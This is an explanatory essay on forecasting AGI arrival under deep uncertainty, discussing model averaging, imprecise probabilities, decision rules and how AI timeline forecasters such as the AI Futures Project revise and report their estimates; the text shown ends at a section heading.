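In the paper's example, a report puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion, but there is a one in a thousand chance that the report's argument is flawed. If the catastrophe has a one in a thousand chance when the argument is flawed, its overall probability is just over one in a million, a thousand times the reported figure. Allowing for error raises very low estimates and lowers very high ones. It changes moderate estimates less, provided the chance of a flaw is small. A simulation of AI development could easily have a one in two chance of being flawed, and then the correction is large even for moderate estimates.

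Ord and colleagues break soundness into three parts: whether the background theory is adequate, whether the model built on it is adequate, and whether the calculations are correct. If a forecaster is 80% sure of the theory, 70% sure of the model given the theory, and 90% sure of the calculations, the chance that all three hold is

0.8 × 0.7 × 0.9 = 50.4%

Each of those figures implies fair confidence, but together they justify only even odds. Calculation errors are also more common than one might expect. The paper cites a check of articles in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* that found errors in about 11% of the statistical results, mostly from rounding and copying. The AI 2027 model had errors too, as titotal found.

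The hardest number to justify is the forecast for the case where the argument is unsound. The 15% in the example could come from a historical prior, a survey or a rival model. If the forecaster used 5% instead, her result would be 47.5%, and if she used 40%, it would be 65%. She can't get this number from the formula, but to use the formula she has to state a number that she would otherwise leave out.

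A second simulation can help, but it helps less if it shares an assumption with the first. If two simulations each have a 50% chance of being unsound, and their flaws are independent, the chance that both are unsound is 25%. Now suppose each still has a 50% chance of being unsound, but both rely on an assumption that has a 40% chance of being false. If their other flaws are independent, the chance that both are unsound is about 42%. However many simulations are built on that assumption, the chance that all of them are unsound can't fall below 40%.

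### Models that share parts

Climate scientists have dealt with this problem for years by forecasting warming with large collections of models from different institutes, often giving each model equal weight. According to *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026), a collection usually includes the models of whichever teams choose to take part, because scientists have no agreed grounds for leaving a model out. One researcher has called this approach "model democracy".

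Climate models aren't independent of one another. Abramowitz, Herger and colleagues (2019), in *Model dependence in multi-model climate ensembles*, write that research groups share literature, ideas, test data and even sections of code, so some models are near-duplicates of others. *ClimateSet* (2023) gives the example of ACCESS-CM2, which uses the same atmospheric model as the HadGEM3 family. Abramowitz and colleagues cite a study in which sharing even one major component, such as the ocean or the atmosphere, made two models' results measurably closer. Agreement between such models may only reflect a shared error.

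Near-duplicates would have a large effect on the three-model example. Suppose two more teams publish feedback models that use much the same equation and also give AGI an 85% chance by 2035. If all five models get equal weight, the forecast becomes

(85 + 85 + 85 + 30 + 4) / 5 = 58%

The forecast has risen from 40% without any new evidence about AI. The forecaster can avoid this by giving the feedback family one-third of the weight and dividing that share among its members. But she then has to decide which models belong to the same family, and real models share some parts and differ in others.

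Agreement between models is sometimes justified. Abramowitz and colleagues note that climate models should agree where observations clearly show how the climate behaves. Similarly, two models of AI progress can reasonably use the same record of chip prices. Agreement is more misleading when both contain the same guess, for example that enough computing power will eventually produce AGI whatever the algorithm. *On constraining projections of future climate using observations and simulations* (2017) distinguishes the differences between models from the errors they all share, which don't show up in the spread of their forecasts.

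Weighting models by past accuracy doesn't reliably solve the problem. The same paper cites work showing that weights can do worse than equal weights when they don't reflect the models' true forecasting skill. Abramowitz and colleagues report that choosing climate models by performance, without considering which ones resemble each other, can give a less accurate average than choosing them at random.

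Surveys, prediction markets and computing-based models have all moved towards earlier dates. Sarma and colleagues treat this as stronger evidence because the methods are independent, though they add that all the methods have serious limitations. The methods are probably less independent than this suggests. The researchers who answer surveys can read about the models, forecasters on Metaculus can read both, and all of them saw ChatGPT and the same benchmark results. Their agreement is still evidence, but it shouldn't count as three separate confirmations, because the same news influenced all three methods.

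### Why average at all

Despite these problems, an average has advantages over a list of three forecasts. One is that it can be scored. If the forecaster publishes 85%, 30% and 4% without weights, one of them will look fairly good whatever happens. If she publishes 40%, her Brier score (lower is better) will be 0.36 if AGI arrives by 2035 and 0.16 if it doesn't. The models' scores would average 0.48 and 0.27 respectively. An arithmetic mean of forecasts never has a worse Brier score than their average score, using the same weights, although it can score worse than the best of them.

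The arithmetic mean of the models' forecasts is also coherent if each model's own probabilities are consistent with one another. The chance of AGI by 2050 will never be lower than the chance by 2035, and the chances of separate outcomes will add up correctly. People who adjust each number by intuition can easily break these rules, as respondents to the AI Impacts survey did when they expected machines to do every task decades before they could do every occupation.

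The strongest reason to average is that people have to make decisions before they know which model is right. Suppose a city can spend $1 million on a programme that will save it $3 million if AGI arrives by 2035 and nothing otherwise. The expected saving exceeds the cost only if the chance of AGI by then is above one-third. Council members who refuse to weight the models still have to vote, and if they vote on expected savings, they are in effect judging that chance to be above or below one-third.

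The council members don't need exact weights. If they give the steady trend a weight of 0.3, the programme is worthwhile as long as they give feedback more than about 0.27 of the remaining 0.7. Judging whether feedback deserves more than that is easier than choosing a precise weight, and the members can see which disagreements would change the vote.

They should average the savings, though, if the savings depend on the model as well as the date. Suppose the programme retrains workers for new jobs and saves money only if AGI arrives through the steady trend. Under feedback, AI would soon take the new jobs too, and a breakthrough would leave no time for retraining. With equal weights, the expected saving is one-third of 30% of $3 million, or $300,000. The programme is then a poor investment, even though the chance of AGI by 2035 is still 40%.

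## Ranges of probability instead of a single number

Council members can settle a vote without agreeing on exact weights, so a forecaster may wonder whether she needs them either. She could report only that the chance of AGI by 2035 is between 20% and 60%, depending on how far one trusts each of the three models. Supporters of imprecise probability think such a range can be a complete and rational belief, and that a single number is often more precise than the evidence justifies. Critics reply that ranges permit bad choices and can make learning impossible.

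### Known odds and unknown odds

The economist Frank Knight, in *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921), separated risk, where people know the odds, from uncertainty, where they don't. A casino faces risk, but a firm launching an entirely new kind of product faces what economists now call Knightian uncertainty, because it has no record of similar launches from which to estimate the odds.

In the same year John Maynard Keynes published his *Treatise on Probability*. He denied that every argument has a numerical probability, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Historical appendix*. *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* (Elga, 2010) quotes his later examples of events with no "calculable probability", including the price of copper in twenty years and the obsolescence of a new invention.

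Keynes also distinguished the probability that evidence supports from the weight of that evidence. Suppose someone has seen one coin land heads on 50 of 100 tosses and knows nothing about a second coin. By Laplace's rule of succession, she gives each coin a 50% chance of heads on the next toss. If each then lands heads, her probability for the first rises to 50.5% and for the second to 67%. She can therefore use ordinary probabilities to show that she has more evidence about the first coin, by stating how much one more toss would change her probability for each. But many people prefer to bet on the first coin, and she has no reason to do so if she maximises expected winnings.

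Daniel Ellsberg made this preference famous in 1961. He described an urn with 90 marbles, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are blue or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue. Many of the same people would rather bet on "blue or yellow" than on "red or yellow", because they know that 60 of the marbles are blue or yellow.

No single set of probabilities fits both choices. If r, b and y are the probabilities of the three colours, the first choice requires r > b, but the second requires b + y > r + y, and so b > r. If blue's probability is instead a range from 0 to 2/3, a cautious person can avoid the bets whose odds she doesn't know.

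The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) reports Al-Najjar and Weinstein's suggestion that people make these choices because they suspect whoever offers the bet of having rigged the unknown part of the urn. A person with precise probabilities could share that suspicion. Some experiments also find the pattern less often than you would expect from its fame. The urn example therefore shows which choices a single probability rules out, but not that people are right to make them.

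### A committee of forecasts

The philosophers Isaac Levi and James Joyce and the statistician Peter Walley developed the alternative. They represent a belief by a set of probability functions, each of which obeys the usual rules. One can picture the set as a committee whose members each hold a definite opinion. The lower probability of an event is the lowest that any member gives it, and the upper probability is the highest. (If the set has no lowest or highest value, the limits take their place.)

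The table applies this to the forecaster's three models: AI speeds up its own development, the current trend continues with bottlenecks, or AGI needs a missing idea. In the first column, each committee member trusts one model completely. In the second, each uses one of the three sets of weights from the averaging example.

| | Across the models | Across the weightings |
|---|---|---|
| AGI by 2035 | 4–85% | 20–60% |
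| AGI by 2050 | 15–97% | 38–79% |
| Never | 1–50% | 9–33% |

The ranges alone don't show which numbers belong together. The member who gives AGI by 2035 a 60% chance gives "never" only 9%, and nobody on the committee gives 60% to the first and 33% to the second. The forecaster should therefore keep the whole set and treat the ranges as a summary.

De Cooman's *Imprecise probabilities* describes Walley's practical interpretation of lower probability as the highest rate at which a person would bet on the event. A forecaster who gives AGI by 2035 a probability of 20–60% would pay up to 20 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it arrives by then, and would sell one for 60 cents or more. Between those prices, she needn't trade. Someone with a single probability of 40% would buy below 40 cents and sell above it.

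Being undecided in this way differs from being indifferent. If she values two bets equally, adding a cent to one makes it the better choice, but if her committee is split, an extra cent will usually leave it split.

A range can also follow from precise judgements. Suppose a forecaster gives a 70% chance that there will be enough computing power for AGI by 2035 and a 60% chance that there will be good enough algorithms, but has no idea how the two are related. The chance of having both lies between 30% (if at least one of the two is certain to be available) and 60% (if good enough algorithms never come without enough computing power). Multiplying the two probabilities gives 42%, which is correct only if they are independent.

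In *Imprecise and Indeterminate Probabilities* (1999), Levi distinguishes two reasons for stating a range of probabilities. On the strict Bayesian view, a person has a definite probability but can describe it only roughly. Levi's own view allows a belief that has no definite probability. Joyce and Walley think that sparse or ambiguous evidence calls for this second kind of belief, even from someone with unlimited time and computing power, so they are claiming more than that people find it hard to choose a number.

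Ranges avoid one weakness of averaging. Near-copies of the feedback model raised the equally weighted average, but they leave the range across models at 4–85%. However, a single implausible model can widen the range, no matter how many plausible ones are included.

### Who gets a seat

If a forecaster adopts a range because any exact weights would be arbitrary, she must still decide which weights to allow. She might set a minimum weight for each model and allow every combination that meets it.

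| Minimum weight for each model | AGI by 2035 |
|---|---|
| None | 4–85% |
| 5% | 9–78% |
| 10% | 15–71% |
| 20% | 25–58% |

She can't tell from the evidence which row to use. If she also gives a 20% weight to "something else", an unknown model whose forecast could be anything from 0% to 100%, her range widens from 20–60% to 16–68%.

Joyce proposes admitting every probability function that the evidence doesn't exclude. For a coin that someone has tossed thousands of times, this leaves a narrow range. For AGI, it could leave nearly every probability, because seventy years without success are compatible with very different forecasts. To get a useful range, a forecaster has to exclude some functions because she finds them implausible, just as she would when choosing weights. This still requires judgement, though less precise judgement than stating a single number.

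### Turning down a sure gain

Elga argues that a perfectly rational person would always have a single probability. He imagines offering someone two bets, one immediately after the other. Here they concern AGI by 2035:

| | AGI by 2035 | No AGI by 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| Bet A | lose $10 | win $15 |
| Bet B | win $15 | lose $10 |

Accepting both offers earns $5 whatever happens. The forecaster knows that both are coming, cares only about money and won't change her mind between them. If she has a single probability, she accepts at least one, because A is worth taking if that probability is below 60% and B if it is above 40%.

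With a range of 4–85%, the expected value of A runs from a gain of $14 to a loss of $6.25, and that of B from a loss of $9 to a gain of $11.25. The natural rule lets her refuse any bet that some committee member would refuse. She may then refuse A and, a moment later, B, and so miss the $5 that taking both would guarantee.

Elga considers several repairs. The bettor could act on the midpoint of her range, but she would then bet as if she had a single probability, which she set out to avoid. She could also adopt a rule that refusing A commits her to accepting B. Elga objects that B has the same consequences for her whether or not she was offered A, so having refused A gives her no reason to treat B differently.

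Other philosophers have defended ranges against Elga's argument. Chandler shows that at least one version of the imprecise model satisfies a slightly weaker form of Elga's principle. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Elga has acknowledged in an erratum that one kind of decision rule for ranges does forbid refusing both bets, although that rule gives odd advice in other cases. Moss's *Credal Dilemmas* (2014) treats the sequence of bets as evidence for imprecise beliefs, comparing it to a moral dilemma in which a person torn between two values may reasonably act on one and later on the other.

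A government could make the mistake Elga describes over AGI. Suppose one programme pays off only if AGI arrives by 2035 and another only if it doesn't, with the same gains and losses as the bets. Ministers who review them in different years might reject each as too speculative. If they review the programmes together, every committee member agrees that accepting both is better than rejecting both, so they avoid the mistake. A divided government could still reject both even if each department used a precise probability. A department that gives AGI by 2035 a 70% chance will reject the programme that resembles A, and one that gives it 30% will reject the other.

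### When evidence widens the range

With a set of probabilities, learning a piece of evidence can widen the range, whatever the evidence turns out to be. This effect is called dilation, and it is surprising because people usually expect to become less uncertain as they learn. A puzzle by the philosopher Roger White shows how it happens, and the puzzle works equally well when it is about AGI.

Suppose a forecaster's probability of AGI by 2035 is 4–85%, and an oracle knows whether it will arrive by then. The oracle writes the true answer on the heads side of a fair coin and the false answer on the tails side, then paints over all other markings. Before the toss, the forecaster gives heads a 50% chance. The coin lands with "yes" facing up, so it has landed heads if AGI will arrive by 2035 and tails if it won't. The forecaster's probability of heads now equals her probability of AGI by 2035,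 which is 4–85%. If the coin had landed with "no" facing up, her probability of heads would have been 15–96%.

Her precise 50% therefore becomes a wide range either way, and she knew beforehand that it would. White concludes that something is wrong with imprecise belief. But each committee member has reasoned correctly, since anyone who is 85% sure that AGI will arrive by 2035 should be 85% sure that the "yes" side is heads. Eva and Stern's *Comparative Opinion Loss* shows that similar losses of opinion arise in a much broader class of theories, so abandoning sets of probabilities wouldn't necessarily avoid them.

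Committee members can easily read the same news about AI in opposite ways, though such evidence rarely has the coin's exact symmetry. Suppose a leading company dismisses half its researchers. The member at 60% thinks AI has probably replaced them and counts the news as two to one in favour of AGI by 2035. The member at 20% suspects that the money is running out and counts it as two to one against. The range widens from 20–60% to 11–75%. News of no dismissals would have brought the members closer together, whereas the coin toss widens the range whichever way it lands.

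Dilation also affects the value of information. I. J. Good proved that someone with precise probabilities who maximises expected value never expects to do worse by looking at free evidence before acting. This theorem fails for ranges of probability, as Molinari (2023) explains in *Trust the Evidence*.

The coin shows why. Before seeing which word faces up, the forecaster would pay 40 cents for a ticket that pays $1 on heads. Afterwards, some committee member values the ticket at as little as 4 or 15 cents, depending on the word, and a cautious rule makes her refuse it at that price. If she plans to follow that rule, she has a reason not to look at the word. Molinari offers a different account of respect for evidence, in which rational people with imprecise beliefs defer to their better-informed selves.

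For AGI, this is a strange reason to avoid commissioning a study, because even if the results split the committee further, the forecaster learns which assumption divides it.

### When evidence can't narrow it

The opposite problem, belief inertia, does more damage to AGI forecasts. If each member of the committee trusts one model completely, no evidence about which model is right will ever narrow the range across models. The member who gives the missing-idea model a weight of 1 gives the others zero, and zero times any likelihood ratio is still zero. New data can still change the inputs within each model.

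Evidence changes the three sets of weights, but slowly. When AI agents complete the month-long software project in the earlier example, the range for AGI by 2035 moves from 20–60% to 27–65%. Both ends rise, as they should, but the range narrows by only two points.

In *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia*, Vallinder argues that the problem affects nearly all the beliefs of anyone who follows Joyce's rule strictly. Someone who allows every prior about a coin of unknown bias starts with a range of 0–100% for heads on the next toss. After 500 heads in 1,000 tosses, the range is still 0–100%, because for every number in it, some prior was strong enough to still give that number after the tosses. Excluding the priors that start near 0% or 100% doesn't help. Vallinder proves that if every other prior is allowed, the starting range never changes, for the same reason.

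Joyce accepts this result for the coin. He says that a person who knows nothing about its bias also has no settled view about how the tosses should change her mind. Walley regards complete ignorance as a trivial case and recommends priors that come close to it but still allow learning. Seamus Bradley likewise argues that inertia isn't a problem for a large class of imprecise beliefs.

The solution is to limit how stubborn a member can be. Suppose each committee member's prior opinion about the coin counts for as much as ten imaginary tosses, which can be any mixture of heads and tails. The range still starts at 0–100%, but after 500 heads in 1,000 real tosses, it narrows to between 500/1,010 and 510/1,010, or 49.5% to 50.5%.

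Giving each model a minimum weight does the same for AGI. With a minimum of 10%, the probability range for 2035 starts at 15–71%. Five independent observations, each as informative as the month-long project, would narrow it to 41–81%.

But no evidence favours ten imaginary tosses or a 10% minimum over other values. Vallinder concludes that the choice of the starting set is largely subjective, which removes much of the supposed advantage of imprecise probability over a single subjective number. His argument seems correct. Ranges still show how much the answer depends on choices that the evidence leaves open, but a forecaster has to use judgement to limit the ranges if she wants to learn anything.

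### Between a number and a range

Ranges are also hard to score. The Brier score is strictly proper, meaning that a forecaster expects her best score only if she reports the probability she holds. *Scoring Imprecise Credences* (Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler, 2016) draws on a theorem that no strictly proper score exists for imprecise probabilities. Forecasters in the AI Digest survey gave ranges for a benchmark result, which others could check by seeing whether the result fell inside them. But if a forecaster gives a probability of "4–85%" that AGI arrives by 2035, neither outcome will show that the range was wrong.

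One compromise is to put a probability distribution over the weights. If the forecaster gives each of her three sets of weights an equal chance of being best, the average is again 40%, so the distribution doesn't change how she should make a single bet on AGI by 2035. It does show readers how far her forecast might move, but someone who couldn't justify weights for the models will find it no easier to justify probabilities for the sets of weights.

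Another compromise is to give each probability function a number for its reliability, as in a model by Peter Gärdenfors and Nils-Eric Sahlin that Elga describes. The decision-maker drops the functions that aren't reliable enough, finds each option's worst expected result under the rest, and chooses the option for which that result is best. Lyon (2017) also replaces a sharp boundary with degrees, treating belief as vague, and presents experimental results supporting a way to make combined forecasts more accurate.

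The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, uses a simpler version. Its 2010 guidance for authors has one scale for probability and another for confidence. "Likely" means a probability of at least 66%, and "very likely" at least 90%. Confidence runs from very low to very high, depending on the quality and consistency of the evidence. In 2013, the panel had high confidence that doubling atmospheric carbon dioxide would likely warm the planet by 1.5 to 4.5°C in the long run, but only medium confidence that warming above 6°C was very unlikely.

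The guidance doesn't explain how someone building a sea wall should use the second scale. In *Climate Change Assessments* (2017), Richard Bradley, Casey Helgeson and Brian Hill propose nesting sets of probabilities, with more confidence that a wider set leaves out nothing important. A decision-maker would use a narrow set when little is at stake and a wider one when a mistake would do more harm.

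The AGI forecaster could state 40% with low confidence, 20–60% with medium confidence and 4–85% with high confidence. A company planning next year's training budget might use the middle range, while a government deciding whether to rebuild its welfare system might use the widest. Readers would learn more from all three estimates than from any one of them. The forecaster must still choose which confidence level to assign to each estimate, and each decision-maker must decide how much confidence the stakes require.

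### When the range changes the decision

People have to make many decisions while the models still give different forecasts. Seamus Bradley gives the example of flood defences, which engineers must design before they know how often floods will come.

Suppose that preparing for AGI costs 10 and fully averts a loss of 60 that would otherwise occur if AGI arrives by 2035. If the probability of arrival by then is p, the expected loss from not preparing is 60p, so preparing is better when p is above 1/6, or about 17%. If a forecaster's range for p is 20% to 60%, the expected loss from not preparing is between 12 and 36, which is more than the cost of preparing. The forecaster would therefore make the same decision using the whole range or any single number within it.

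The range of 16–68%, which allowed for an unknown model, just fails this test, because not preparing costs only 9.6 at its lower end. Across the individual models, the disagreement is clear:

| | p = 4% | p = 85% | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected cost of preparing | 10 | 10 | 7.6 |
| Expected cost of not preparing | 2.4 | 51 | 41 |

Levi's basic condition allows any option that is best according to at least one member of the set, so here it allows both. His theory can add conditions based on the person's values, but probabilities alone don't settle the choice.

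Two other rules both favour preparing. Maximin expected utility, which Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler formalised, chooses the option with the best worst-case expected result. The expected loss is never more than 10 with preparation, but can reach 51 without it. Minimax regret compares each option with the best one available at each probability, and chooses the option whose largest shortfall is smallest. Preparing is at most 7.6 worse than the alternative, at a probability of 4%, while not preparing is up to 41 worse, at 85%.

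The two rules can lead to different choices. If the range were 4–25%, not preparing would cost 15 at worst, so the committee would still prepare under maximin. But the largest regret would be 7.6 for preparing and only 5 for not preparing, so it would not prepare under minimax regret. Maximin depends only on the upper end of the range here. The committee would prepare whenever that end exceeded 17%, even if most members thought that AGI by 2035 was almost impossible.

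In this example, minimax regret favours preparing exactly when the midpoint of the range is above 1/6. The midpoint of 4–85% is 44.5%, so the forecaster ends up acting as if that were her probability. Elga thinks this kind of precision defeats the purpose of a range.

Adding an option can also change which of the existing options the rule selects, even if the new one isn't selected. Suppose the forecaster can also take a bet that wins 40 if AGI doesn't arrive by 2035 and loses 78 if it does. If the probability of arrival is 4%, the bet has an expected gain of about 35, which raises the largest regret for preparing to about 45. The largest regret is still 41 for not preparing, and it is about 50 for the bet. The rule therefore switches from preparing to not preparing, although the cost of preparing and the loss it averts haven't changed.

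In robust decision making, which Robert Lempert and colleagues developed at RAND, analysts test a proposed plan in many simulated futures and look for the conditions in which it fails badly. They then change the plan and test it again until it does tolerably well across most of the futures. The method focuses more on improving a plan than on ranking a fixed list of options. Water agencies in the western United States have used it to plan for an uncertain climate. Sarma and colleagues also list robustness to shocks among the qualities an AI strategy needs.

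In the preparation example, an analyst might add a plan to watch and wait. Monitoring AI for warning signs costs 2 now, and hurried preparations cost 12 more if the signs appear. Suppose that the hurried preparations also avert the whole loss if the signs come in time, and that 10% of the futures without AGI by 2035 produce a false alarm. The table gives the expected costs.

| Plan | Missing idea | Steady trend | Feedback |
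|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 2.4 | 18 | 51 |
| Prepare now | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Watch, with signs in time 90% of the time | 3.8 | 7.9 | 16.5 |
| Watch, with signs in time 50% of the time | 4.6 | 13.6 | 32.8 |

If warnings are reliable, watching is tolerable under all three models, and its largest regret is 6.5, compared with 7.6 for preparing now. That advantage disappears if the chance of a timely warning falls below about 87%. Warnings are most likely to be late under the feedback model, where progress keeps speeding up and a missed warning does the most damage.

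The planner still has to judge how likely the warnings are to come late and how much loss is tolerable. But she can also improve the plan, for example by starting the slowest preparations now and leaving the rest until the warning signs appear.

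## How working forecasters report deep uncertainty

Forecasters can show doubt about their models by publishing the weight they give each one, or by publishing several ranges with a level of confidence for each. Few people who forecast AGI do either. Most publish a single curve, and readers have to guess how much of its width comes from doubt about the model and how much from uncertain inputs.

### One wide curve

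Toby Ord forecasts transformative AI, which he loosely defines as AI that could take over the world if its goals were wrong and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. His essay for Forethought gives a median of 2038 and an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years ahead. He therefore gives a 10% chance that it arrives before about 2029 and a 10% chance that it arrives after about 2126 or never.

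Ord argues that well-informed people disagree despite having seen the evidence. A forecaster who gives a narrow range must assume that she judges the evidence better than her peers do, and between two equals that assumption is right only half the time. Many of these people also give wide ranges themselves. Ord divides Daniel Kokotajlo's forecast, which has a median of 2030, into American presidential terms. It gives a 28% chance of arrival in the current term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after and 24% later still. By this forecast, an official who planned only for the most likely term would have a 65% chance of planning for the wrong one.

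Ord's curve shows how unsure he is, but not which factors make him unsure. Someone who expects today's methods to stall could draw the same long right tail as someone who expects decades of regulation.

### When disagreement justifies width

Ord's argument works best when peers have the same evidence, mean the same event and still disagree. Their disagreement shows that the evidence leaves room for judgement, so a forecaster with no reason to prefer her own judgement should spread out her probability. One of his examples comes close to meeting these conditions. In 2023 Kokotajlo, Ajeya Cotra and Ege Erdil all forecast when AI could replace 99% of fully remote jobs, and their medians were far apart. Ord thinks a mixture of their three curves would be a reasonable forecast.

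If the peers are forecasting different events, some of the width of their combined forecast comes from differing definitions. Suppose two forecasters both expect AI to do 99% of remote jobs in 2032 and to double the pace of science in 2042. If one publishes the first date and the other publishes the second, a mixture of their curves will suggest that they disagree by ten years when they actually agree. Ord states the threshold for each forecast he cites, but the thresholds range from doing remote work to being able to take over the world, so the spread across all the forecasts overstates the disagreement about any one threshold.

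Forecasters can agree on a definition of AGI that isn't useful. Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with strong records on short-term questions, pooled its members' AGI forecasts in 2022 and again in January 2023. It defined AGI as an AI that could pass a Turing test with hostile judges. Readers objected that an AI might transform the economy without passing this test, or might pass it but cost too much to change the economy much.

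Widening a forecast may be the wrong response when peers have different evidence. For example, the METR researchers who investigated Anthropic saw evidence that outsiders can't. According to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, they think the company's progress has become 1.3 to 3 times as fast. An outsider who trusts them should move her forecast towards theirs, rather than widen it to cover both views, because they know more. But she has to decide how far to trust them, since METR admits that readers must rely on its judgement more than is ideal.

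Forecasters who influence one another may have the opposite problem of disagreeing too little. Suppose six forecasters share an error that is typically five years, and each adds an independent error of about three. Their dates would have a spread of about three years, but their average would typically be wrong by about five.

AGI forecasters influence one another. Eli Lifland's median moved from 2038 to 2035 in mid-2024, according to AI Futures Project, and he thinks this was partly because he spent time around people with shorter timelines. In November 2026, METR's findings surprised many of these forecasters at once. METR's own team hadn't expected much acceleration, according to thezvi, and the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

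Lasting disagreement among peers is a good reason to avoid a narrow forecast, but it doesn't show how wide the forecast should be. To set the width, the forecaster also needs to know how much of the disagreement comes from definitions and how many of her peers' errors she is likely to share.

### What the model gives and what its authors believe

The AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, publishes its model's results alongside each author's own estimates. The gap between them shows some of the authors' doubt about whether the model is built correctly. In August 2026 the model gave a 70% chance of an "automated coder" by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. The team defines an automated coder as AI so useful for coding that the leading company would rather lay off its human programmers than stop using it. Brendan Halstead, one of the authors, thought the model too confident and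 lowered the figures to 60% and 80%.

We can't tell from his cut how much he trusts the model, because different levels of trust could produce the same cut. He could think the model has an 80% chance of being sound and, if it is unsound, give automated coding a 20% chance by 2030 and 40% by 2035. He could also give the model only a 50% chance of being sound and, if it is unsound, put those chances at 50% and 70%.

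Lifland sets his dates later than his model's to allow for mistakes nobody has found yet. In 2025, the model gave December 2028 for a superhuman coder, and he moved the date to 2030. By August 2026 he thought 2030 looked closer to the truth. He made a smaller adjustment to the new model's dates because the team had tested it more thoroughly.

Kokotajlo's doubts also affect his choice of inputs. In a simple version of the forecast, he estimates that AI makes programmers at AI companies twice as fast, a gain of 1 over working without it. He expects the gain to double every five months, and automated coding to arrive when programmers are 20 times as fast, a gain of 19:

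log₂(19 / 1) = 4.2 doublings, and 4.2 × 5 = 21 months

Counting from August 2026, that gives May 2028. Surveys of Anthropic's employees suggested a doubling time of 3.6 months, which would give November 2027. Kokotajlo chose a doubling time of five months partly because Lifland and Greenblatt, whose opinions he respects, thought the gain was growing more slowly. Deferring to them made the date six months later, and readers can work that out only because he explained his choice.

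The authors also publish the weights they give to three methods of estimating when coding will be automated. The methods extend trends in how much AI speeds up programmers, in AI companies' revenue and in time horizons. The three methods gave similar dates, and Kokotajlo became slightly more confident because he regarded the results as independent. But they all feed into the same model of AI development, and each author chose the inputs for all three. The authors concede that they may have unconsciously favoured inputs that confirmed their views. The weights reflect their uncertainty about which trend to extend, but not about the rest of the model.

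### A scenario read as a date

AI Futures Project complains that *The Guardian*, *Inc.* and the *Daily Mirror* implied that its authors had been confident that a milestone such as AGI would arrive in 2027. Four outlets also mistook the default forecast on its website, which used Lifland's inputs, for Kokotajlo's view. In the Japanese trade press, *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？* (一色, 2026) described the next model as pushing the expected date back by about four years.

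The launch publicity made this misreading easier. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, by one of the scenario's contributors, says "we think" coding agents will cause an intelligence explosion in 2027 and superintelligence will follow by early 2028. The uncertainty appears in the subtitle, "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated". Ord observes that academics may hope people will read a named year as a median, but most people treat it as the date when they can start complaining that nothing has happened.

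The authors' medians for AGI have moved both ways:

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| End of 2022 | 2027 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

Three months after the entry in the last row, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median forecast for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. It also noted that the team had promised to move its forecasts earlier as well as later.

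A record like this is most useful when it includes the reasons for each change. The roboticist Hans Moravec predicted in 1988 that AGI would arrive in 2010, and in 1999 he changed the date to 2040, according to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025). The two dates alone don't show whether he changed his model or only its inputs. Lifland's notes do show this for some of his own revisions, such as the one that followed the corrections to the AI 2027 model.

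thezvi argues in *AI #194* that short-timeline forecasters should lose some credibility, but not all of it, if 2027 passes without a major AI milestone. Suppose one forecaster gives such a milestone a 60% chance of arriving in 2027 and another gives it 5%. If it doesn't arrive, the first had given that outcome a 40% chance and the second 95%, so the result favours the second by about 2.4 to 1. If it does arrive, the result favours the first by 12 to 1.

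### The November revision

The AI Futures Project revised its forecasts again on 10 November 2026, mainly because of METR's report on Anthropic. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) says all its authors think a "superhuman AI researcher", which could automate AI research, will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development much. They give a 35–65% chance that AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks will arrive before 2028. According to thezvi's *Quickly, There’s No Time*, Lifland's median for the AI researcher had been around 2030. Thezvi himself gives it somewhat less than a 50% chance of arriving in 2027.

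The update's title ends "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". It leaves out the condition and the uncertainty, so it could easily lead to the same misreading as before.

The authors used several methods to date the superhuman AI researcher:

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Full AI Futures Model, keeping only runs that match METR's finding | February 2027 |
| Extending recent gains in AI's judgement about research | July or September 2027 |
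| Extending the speed-up that each point on Epoch's index brings | July or December 2027 |
| Extending the share of Anthropic's research that AI does | late 2027 |
| Extending speed-ups that staff report | mid-2028 |

The dates fall within about a year and a half of one another, but all the methods rely heavily on METR's estimate or on data from Anthropic. If Anthropic is unusual, or METR overestimated how much AI contributed to the speed-up, most of the dates will be wrong in the same direction.

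The authors calculate that AI has made progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. In August even their most aggressive version of the model had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up that large by November. To get the February date, they kept only the runs in which it happened. This updates the model's inputs, but such a surprising result is also evidence against the model itself. Suppose a forecaster had given the model a weight of 80% and "something else" 20%, and thinks that an unknown model would have given this result a 20% chance. The AI Futures Model's weight then falls to

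(0.8 × 0.04) / (0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.2) = 44%

She should then trust the February date less than she trusted the model's dates in August. The team looked for the model's mistake but reached no firm conclusion.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, separates two conclusions that the same evidence might support. He now believes much more strongly that AI will automate AI research sooner than he had thought, but only moderately more strongly that progress will keep accelerating after that. AI labour has already roughly doubled the pace of progress without running short of computing power for experiments. He thinks this rules out the strongest claims about bottlenecks, but bottlenecks could still appear later.

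This tells readers more than a new median would. In the three-model example, Davidson's first conclusion changes the dates within the feedback model, and his second moves some weight to that model from the steady trend. In a revised version six days later, Davidson makes clear that the update towards shorter timelines depends on taking METR's report at face value. *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (Mother Jones, 2026) quotes a sceptic who complained that the report "is missing too much". Cotra, who works at METR, agreed that the debate urgently needs more and better evidence.

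### If nobody slows down

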